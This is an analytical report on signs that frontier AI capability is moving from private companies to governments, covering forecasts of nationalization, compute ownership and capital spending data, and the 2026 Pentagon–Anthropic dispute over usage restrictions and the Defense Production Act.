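# Signs that frontier AI capability is moving from companies to governments

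## What would count as a shift from companies to governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, have built nearly all of these models since 2024, while governments have acted mainly as customers, testers and regulators. For a technology with obvious military uses this is unusual. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts it with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which states had a much larger hand. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.)

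Many people in and around the US government expect the state to take a larger part in frontier AI, and some expect it to take over. Since 2024, many events have looked like the beginning of this, including orders, contracts, testing agreements and threats against companies, but they differ widely in what they gave the state. To judge them, it helps to set signposts, which are events named in advance that would show the balance between companies and governments shifting.

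### What frontier AI takes, and who had it in 2024

A developer of frontier models needs compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), a great deal of money, and skilled researchers. The largest training runs, the computations that produce a model from data, occupy a whole data centre for weeks or months. They produce the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so the weights are the one ingredient that a thief, or an official with a court order, could take in full.

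Training a frontier model costs a government far more if it doesn't already have a computing cluster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at about $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. The cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a pace that would take the largest to about $1 billion by 2027. For four models, the paper also estimates the cost of the whole development process. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of that cost, including share awards, and energy for 2 to 6%. A government can probably buy chips more easily than it can match what AI companies pay their researchers.

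The final training run is also a small part of the work. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data. Epoch's researchers conclude that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. The cheapest way for a state to get a frontier model may well be to obtain a company's staff and methods. A data centre alone would not be enough, and owning one is not necessary, since OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip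 Users Explorer*.

Governments had very little frontier AI capability in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) counts the year's "notable" models, a wider class than the frontier, by who made them. Companies alone made 55, companies and universities together made five, and a company working with a government made one. No government made one by itself. Industry's share rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, so the balance was still moving towards companies in the year before most of the events this report covers. American developers made 40 of the models, Chinese developers made 15 and European developers made three.

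Spending was just as lopsided. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, while US public spending on AI contracts was $831 million in 2023, the highest among the countries Stanford HAI compared. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares the same private total with about $3.3 billion of federal research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal figure excludes defence, so the true gap is somewhat smaller, though nobody outside the government can say by how much. Companies also held most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses, according to Segal, so officials had to ask them what a new model could do.

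### Capability, access and control

A state has capability when it can build and run frontier models itself. It has access when it can use someone else's, and control when it can direct, delay or block what their owner does. People often call all three "government control of AI", but a state can gain one without gaining the others.

The clearest example dates from June 2026, when the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that officials believed someone had found a way round the model's safeguards, while Anthropic held that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The government temporarily controlled access to a model it could not have offered itself, but the restriction did not give it the weights, the chips to run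 them or the engineers to build a successor.

Governments also commonly have access to models they don't control. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work but did not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could use the models but could not set the terms, and the two sides fell out over this in early 2026.

### Three forecasts

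*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes scenarios with widely varying levels of government involvement. Under "Light-Touch", companies continue to develop AI with limited government intervention, much as in 2025. Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. Three other forecasts also expect governments to step in but disagree about how.

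Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most drastic prediction in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the US government acts quickly after a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or after the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American AI companies. The leading companies merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, where they accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner does not insist on state ownership. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing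 or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, the cloud providers and the AI companies.

Aschenbrenner's main reason is espionage. He thinks no private company could keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that offers some support: companies may be unable to prevent theft by well-resourced states without government assistance. But assistance with security is much less than a merger, so Aschenbrenner also needs his arguments about the chain of command over a decisive weapon and about safety under competitive pressure. He expects the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so events up to December 2026 can show whether its preconditions are being met but cannot yet refute his forecast.

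In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

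In August 2024, Cheng and Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* that a single project was unlikely. They distinguish total nationalization, in which a government takes full ownership and control of an industry, from soft nationalization, in which it uses one policy lever after another to gain influence over companies that stay in private hands. They list thirteen sets of levers and order many of them from mild to severe. For compute, the state might first require companies to report what they have, then impose caps and permits, then allocate compute centrally, and at the extreme take over the major clusters. Other sets cover oversight, staff, customers, security and shareholdings. The shareholding levers range from a minority stake, through a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, to a complete buyout.

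*Soft Nationalization* argues against a government takeover mainly because the government could get what it wants more cheaply with policy levers. It adds that a takeover would be hard in practice, since Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and their AI development was tightly bound up with the rest of their business, while the chip maker Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. A takeover would also be hard politically, because American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. One reader, Akash, objected that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles. The reply was that ownership differs from control, and a state that already controls the uses it cares about gains little by owning the rest. That reply is sound as long as the state's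 worries stay confined to a few uses.

Soft nationalization is hard to test as a forecast because almost any government action fits it. It becomes testable if we check whether successive measures grow more intrusive, whether they outlast the crisis that prompted them, and whether the companies remain separate and private. A sudden merger of the companies would count against it, as would several years in which officials threatened many measures but kept few in place.

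The third forecast is the most recent and gives an order of events. In June 2026 The Cairo Review carried an essay that expects the United States to escalate in stages. The first is visibility, in which companies report on their models, computing clusters and incidents and the government evaluates the models. Next comes conditional permission. At that point officials get access to frontier training runs, hold up certain deployments, restrict the release of weights and have a say over dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. In the last stage, operational integration, companies run classified development streams, depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and allocate capacity as the government directs. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. (For China the essay expects the state to steer its companies and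 seldom to seize them.)

Four triggers could push Washington towards the last stage or beyond it:

- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe;
- the government loses visibility, for instance by learning of a major training run too late;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override the company;
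- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, changes the calculation.

Because the essay appeared after several of the events it interprets, only events from the summer of 2026 onwards can really test it. Its weak point is the order of its stages, since parts of the third arrived before the first was complete. By the essay's own account, Claude was already being used in classified settings, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, was reportedly using Mythos, while official testing of models was still voluntary. This suggests that the stages are three kinds of government involvement that can advance at different speeds, which is a reason to track each one separately.

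### Six signposts

The forecasts together suggest six things to watch for. The strongest evidence of capability would be a government-directed training run at frontier scale, in which officials set the aim, pay for the work and keep the weights. A contract under which a company adapts its commercial model for an agency would be much weaker evidence, since the know-how stays with the company. One successful run at a public laboratory would be some evidence, but less than it seems. If the leading developers use nine-tenths of their research compute for work other than final training runs, as Epoch estimates OpenAI does, a state with one good model and no research programme would soon fall behind.

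Compute requisition means that a government orders chip makers or data-centre operators to serve it ahead of their private customers, or instead of them. The United States would most likely use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and direct how private industry allocates goods and services. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use it to direct so much compute to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though ownership of the companies would not change. This relies on a literal reading of the Act, and it is disputed whether such measures are feasible, particularly without support from Congress or the courts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act much more mildly, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. That was not requisition, because the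 government received information but no chips. An agency that rents cloud capacity at the market rate is not requisitioning compute either.

Security clearance requirements would count as a shift if company staff without a clearance could no longer work on any frontier model, including commercial ones. The state would then have a veto over who does the work. *Soft Nationalization* lists clearances alongside limits on researchers' foreign travel and, at the extreme, government employment of key people. An AI company that clears one team to serve the Pentagon is following normal practice, since defence contractors already clear the staff who work on classified projects.

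A state-controlled data centre counts as a shift only if it is large enough for frontier work and a public body decides who uses it. The size requirement rules out the sort of academic cloud, with a few hundred million dollars of compute, that Aschenbrenner dismisses as beside the point. A private data centre on government land fails the second requirement unless the lease gives officials a say over its use, and so does a private venture that politicians have endorsed. The standard example of such a venture is Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI and its partners. Its capital and decisions were private, so it was if anything evidence of how much companies could do without the state. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* nevertheless took it for a step towards the Manhattan Project that Aschenbrenner expected. The spending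 was on a similar scale, at roughly $100 billion a year, about what the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost at their peak as a share of the American economy.

A collapse of private funding would not by itself give a government anything. If investors stopped paying for the next generation of models, progress at the frontier might slow, or the frontier might pass to the few corporations able to pay from their own profits. It would count as a shift if a developer could no longer finance frontier work and a state stepped in as funder or owner and acquired a say in return. A fall in share prices, however steep, would not count. A government that buys a small stake in a healthy company has made an investment, and its power over the company depends on the voting rights that come with the stake.

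The last sign is government power over the release of models or weights. A government has this power if an official can delay, block or attach conditions to a release and the company cannot refuse without penalty. The executive order of June 2026 does not formally create it. The order rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access before release, which The Cairo Review calls "state access without formal state control". It is less clear whether access is voluntary in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects it early whatever the order says. The best evidence is what happens to a company that declines. A ban on publishing weights is also control over release, whereas an order to hand over a copy would give the government half of capability, because it could run the model without the company but could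 not build the next one.

### A scale for how far each sign has moved

The table's 0-to-4 scale was created for this report, and no agency or research group uses it. The right-hand column applies it to power over release.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No event | Companies alone decide when to release |
| 1 | Someone in office proposes or threatens the step | A senator drafts a licensing bill |
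| 2 | The state takes the step once, or for a limited time | An agency orders one model off the market for some weeks |
| 3 | A standing rule or regular practice exists | Every frontier model needs a permit before release |
| 4 | The state can do it without the company | An agency holds the weights and decides for itself who may use the model |

Some steps take much longer than others. A government can go from level 1 to level 2 in an afternoon by sending a letter, while going from level 3 to level 4 may take years of hiring and building. For funding, level 2 would be one rescue of a frontier developer or one state shareholding in it, level 3 would be a regular public subsidy that developers depend on, and level 4 would be a frontier programme that runs on public money alone.

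Scores can also fall. The 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. If reporting had been one of the signposts, it would have been at level 3 until the order's reversal in January 2025 and at level 2 afterwards, because the state had used the power for a limited time. Repeals like this, court defeats and threats that officials quietly drop all count as movement towards companies, and they count as much as a new rule does in the other direction.

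### Announcements and secrets

Most mistakes in this field come from counting announcements as events. The Manhattan Project recommendation of 2024 came from an official body, was unanimous and named the legal tools, but it was still advice to Congress. It stays at level 1 unless Congress funds a programme or the Pentagon issues the rating. The same goes for a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads it as contingency planning, which seems right. When companies announce promised investments or partnerships with ministries, those announcements deserve the same caution until chips, money or authority change hands.

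A reader could also wrongly assume that nothing has happened because nothing has been made public. Aschenbrenner recalls in a footnote that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. A separate secret programme would be difficult to hide today because it would have to draw chips, electricity and well-known researchers away from companies. Quiet influence inside a company would be much easier to hide. Another reader of *Soft Nationalization* asked whether the US government could informally, and without announcing it, gain as much say over a company's decisions as nationalization would bring. Nothing in the public record rules that out. A score of 0 therefore means only that no event has become public. It is stronger evidence that nothing has changed with data centres, which need permits and power lines, than that nothing has changed in the dealings between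 an intelligence agency and a company's management.

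## The private build-up of computing power and money since 2024

Companies own nearly all the big AI data centres that have opened since 2024, and sites that large are hard to hide. This pattern of ownership is the strongest evidence that the balance has moved away from governments. It is mainly evidence about capability and much less about control, since a government may still be able to give orders to the owners.

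### Who owns the machines

Nobody publishes a full list of the world's AI computers. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on owners to submit results voluntarily, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run its benchmark. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) therefore compiled their own dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements and the Top500. They found about 500 machines that stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI training, and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI machine at the time.

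In 2019 companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and public bodies owned about 60%. By March 2025 companies owned about 80% and public bodies about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. "Public" includes universities, so governments' own share was smaller than the public share.

The top of the ranking also passed from government to companies. Summit, a US government machine, led in 2019. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's performance and about $7 billion of hardware. The largest public machine had 22% of Colossus's performance. The date companies took the lead depends on how performance is measured. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, a government machine called Frontier was still ahead in mid-2023. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, also ranks machines by their fastest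 format. By that measure, Frontier was second from its first day in May 2022, slightly behind a Microsoft cluster.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. The sample is small enough that one missed machine can noticeably change the totals. But governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so most of the missing machines are probably private, and the true private share in 2025 was more likely above 80% than below it. Coverage is better for the machines that matter most here, and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

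Newer estimates use a different method and point the same way. Epoch AI now works out who owns the world's AI chips from chip makers' revenue, company filings and analysts' reports. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes the holdings of xAI, Chinese companies and specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave, so governments own far less than 29%. Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, and the big owners that Epoch AI tracks hold about three quarters of that Nvidia compute. Smaller cloud firms may own most of the rest.

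Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects meant to strengthen the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. National governments champion these projects, but Epoch AI notes that corporations generally own them, so the figure does not measure state ownership.

The largest individual sites are private too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 is second, with about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third, with about 824. By comparison, the US government's Summit supercomputer needed 13 megawatts in 2019. The five largest sites under construction, due for completion in 2027 and 2028, are also company projects. These figures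 are estimates from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and they are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the underlying survey covered an estimated 44% of world AI compute in September 2026, so it could have missed a government site, though one this large would be hard to overlook in satellite images.

### What the companies are spending

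Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent a record $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). They raised their spending plans for 2026 as the year went on. The figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
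|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The October total is nearly 1.8 times what the four companies spent in 2025. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, bringing the maximum for the five companies to $828 billion. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

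Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it invested in the third quarter. Cloud data centres also run a lot of ordinary business software. The companies do not publish an AI-only figure, so the totals are an upper limit on their AI spending.

Even after a generous discount, the four companies' investment far exceeds public research budgets. The $3.3 billion that Segal gives for federal non-defence AI research equals about three days of their investment in 2025, or about a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because a research budget pays mostly for people and projects, while capital spending pays for buildings and chips. The gap is narrower between government and private computing systems, but still wide. The most expensive government systems that Pilz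 and colleagues found cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as Colossus. Measured as a share of the economy, the four companies plan to invest about seven times as much in 2026 as the Manhattan or Apollo project took at its peak.

Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible, in February 2026, that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. OpenAI has an interest in looking that important, but these totals make the claim easy to believe.

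Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little hardware and rent computing power with revenue and investors' money. Both have raised enough money to expand their compute faster than the world total is growing, according to Epoch AI. An August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

However, the cloud companies' own cash is running down. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year before. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Technology shares fell that autumn partly because investors doubted that such spending could pay off. Even so, Fitzgerald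 and several of the banks that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites expect spending of about $1 trillion in 2027. A sudden stop in spending would slow the private build-up but would not give governments any more chips.

### How a state's share falls while its compute grows

A government can buy more computing power every year and still lose ground. The state's share, S, shows why:

S = state compute / (state compute + private compute)

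In 2019 the public sector held roughly 60% of the computing power in public and private clusters, and companies held roughly 40%. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, the total computing power of public-sector clusters grew about 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew about 2.7-fold.

| Years passed | Public compute | Private compute | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
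| 1 | 108 | 108 | 50% |
| 2 | 194 | 292 | 40% |
| 4 | 630 | 2,126 | 23% |
| 6 | 2,041 | 15,497 | 12% |

After six years the public sector has 34 times as much compute as it started with, but its share has fallen from 60% to 12%. The dataset's own figure for 2025 is about 15%. Rounded growth rates and the mixed-ownership category probably account for most of the difference.

If public compute grows 1.8-fold a year and private compute 2.7-fold, the ratio of public to private compute falls by a third each year, however large the public purchases look in the news. The public share, S, rises only if public compute grows faster than private compute. Suppose a state has 15 units of compute and companies have 85. If private compute grows 2.7-fold in a year, the state's compute must also grow 2.7-fold to stay at 15% of the total. To reach 30% within that year, it would have to grow about 6.6-fold.

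The public share of AI compute may have fallen since early 2025, when it was 15%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's total AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If public compute had kept growing 1.8-fold a year, its share would have dropped to about 8% after one year. This estimate mixes two datasets, so it is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the public share for 2026.

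Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference in growth to how the machines are used. Governments usually build a few systems for research, while companies use theirs to train models and serve millions of customers, so each round of investment produces better products, more users and more investment. Public laboratories have no such source of money and have to request funding for each new machine.

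S can also rise without any construction. If the state in the example took over a quarter of the private machines, S would immediately go from 15% to 36%. A fall in S therefore doesn't reliably show what a government could do in an emergency, if it had the legal power and was willing to use it. S also counts all AI chips equally, although Epoch AI points out that most of them probably do not serve the frontier developers. A state with a fairly small share could compete if it put all its chips into one frontier programme.

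### Who trains the leading models

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five of the world's top frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, which gives a sense of how large such a programme would have to be. The estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI work in 2024. The table's last column gives Stanford HAI's count of each company's "notable" models in 2025.

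| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Hardware | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Mostly rented | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company's | 12 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Mostly rented | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company's | 3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own | 5 |

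The intervals are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, because outsiders have to guess how these companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses. The first two could easily be in the reverse order. But all five are companies, and each used more than half a million H100-equivalents.

The European Union's planned "gigafactories" give a sense of how much computing power public money can buy. A policy brief by the European think tank interface describes a plan for five sites, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of their capital cost. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of seven sites for about €30 billion. Seven sites of the minimum size would together hold a little more than SpaceXAI was using a year earlier, and private investors would have to provide much of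 the money.

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count on their own, and another five with universities. Universities alone made one, and the remaining two are listed as "other". The count has no separate category for governments. Industry's share was already so high in 2024 that it had little room to rise. American developers made 50 of the models and Chinese developers made 30, including 11 from Alibaba, the most of any Chinese company. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the highest-ranked general-purpose models.

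Model counts are also a partial indicator of skill, since a company that trains several large models a year gets practice that no public laboratory has had. Outsiders can now learn less of this skill from publications. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this lack of disclosure may make it hard for governments to follow gains in capability, and suggest requiring companies to report on their largest machines.

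The gap in knowledge also affects security. Segal argues that a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared, or that they could remain unaware of serious weaknesses in the systems they depend on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, a field where one would expect government code-breakers to be ahead. Officials received important security findings from private laboratories and depended on them to pass the findings on. This one episode does not show that companies now lead in cryptography, since intelligence agencies do not publish what they know.

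### When the state can command the owner

All these ownership figures are based on legal title. Epoch AI classes a machine as private if a commercial entity owns it, which may mean little in a country such as China, where the government can tell that entity what to do. Segal writes that the Communist Party is in command in China, setting long-term strategy and steering private companies towards the government's goals, even though the companies' interests and the government's don't always coincide. Outsiders can't easily reclassify the Chinese machines, because Epoch AI conceals their names and rounds their figures to protect its sources.

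China had about 15% of the computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025. If all of it belonged to the state and none was already counted as public, the public share would rise from 15% to roughly 30%, or roughly 35% if every machine in mixed ownership were also counted. Both figures are well below the 2019 share of 60%, which includes no such adjustment.

China's compute is uncertain, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers may have brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought openly since 2022. If China's true share were 30%, twice the dataset's figure, the same assumptions would give a public share of about 46%. Undercounting China could therefore change the estimated public share a great deal, but not the direction it has moved since 2019. Chinese officials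 can also command less computing power than American companies own. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

In the United States, the objection rests less on the government having standing command of private machines than on its being able to rent them. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can use private machines through cloud services, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A rich government could afford the rent. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate Epoch AI assumes for renting H100s in 2025, three months on a machine of that size would cost about $860 million. That is roughly a quarter of the federal budget for non-defence AI research, and far less than the $7 billion cost of the hardware.

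A low S is therefore not much of an obstacle to Washington for a single training run. Finding people who know how to do it would be harder, as would keeping enough compute for the years of experiments that a frontier programme needs. Renting also makes the government dependent on the cloud companies. Who owns the machines hardly matters as long as the government and the companies want the same thing. If they fall out, the companies can decline to renew the lease, unless the government has a legal power to compel them.

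## The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the strongest law the US government has for compelling a private supplier. In February 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic. He never did, and instead tried to shut the company out of defence work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

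### Two red lines and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time, these limits did not bother the Pentagon. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

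The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days to do so, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026).

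Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that "lawful" was not enough of a limit, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous operations, because Anthropic did not think it could yet run them reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

The Pentagon's position was that no supplier should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power". That overstated Anthropic's power under the contract, which set limits on use but gave the company no way to see how the Pentagon used a deployed model or to switch it off. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, testified that Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception, an arrangement a military planner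 would understandably dislike.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* quotes a defence official saying the two sides were still talking because "we need them and we need them now". The two threats were hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using, while invoking the DPA implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

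Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, along with a much wider ban on military contractors, suppliers and partners doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Both men still expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. That was also a threat to compel service, though he did not name the DPA.

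### The supply chain risk designation in court

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems because someone might sabotage them. Congress created the power in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same morning Michael, who had written the memorandum calling the company hostile, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

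The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit appeals court (three judges) |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
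| First ruling | 26 March: measures blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and ruled that all the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In his memorandum, Michael had held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it, and the penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal. By then the government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. MeriTalk reported that Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

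The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the model would not perform when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

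The split is partly explained by the different statutes, because an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the courts also disagree about what the Pentagon was punishing. The government argued before Lin that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the measures came only when it refused the clause. Lin answered that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company. She also read one government filing as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures, because officials feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed.

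The rulings conflict less in their practical effects than in their reasoning. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying, and that is roughly what the D.C. Circuit allowed. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a fair argument for dropping Anthropic, but a poor one for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting.

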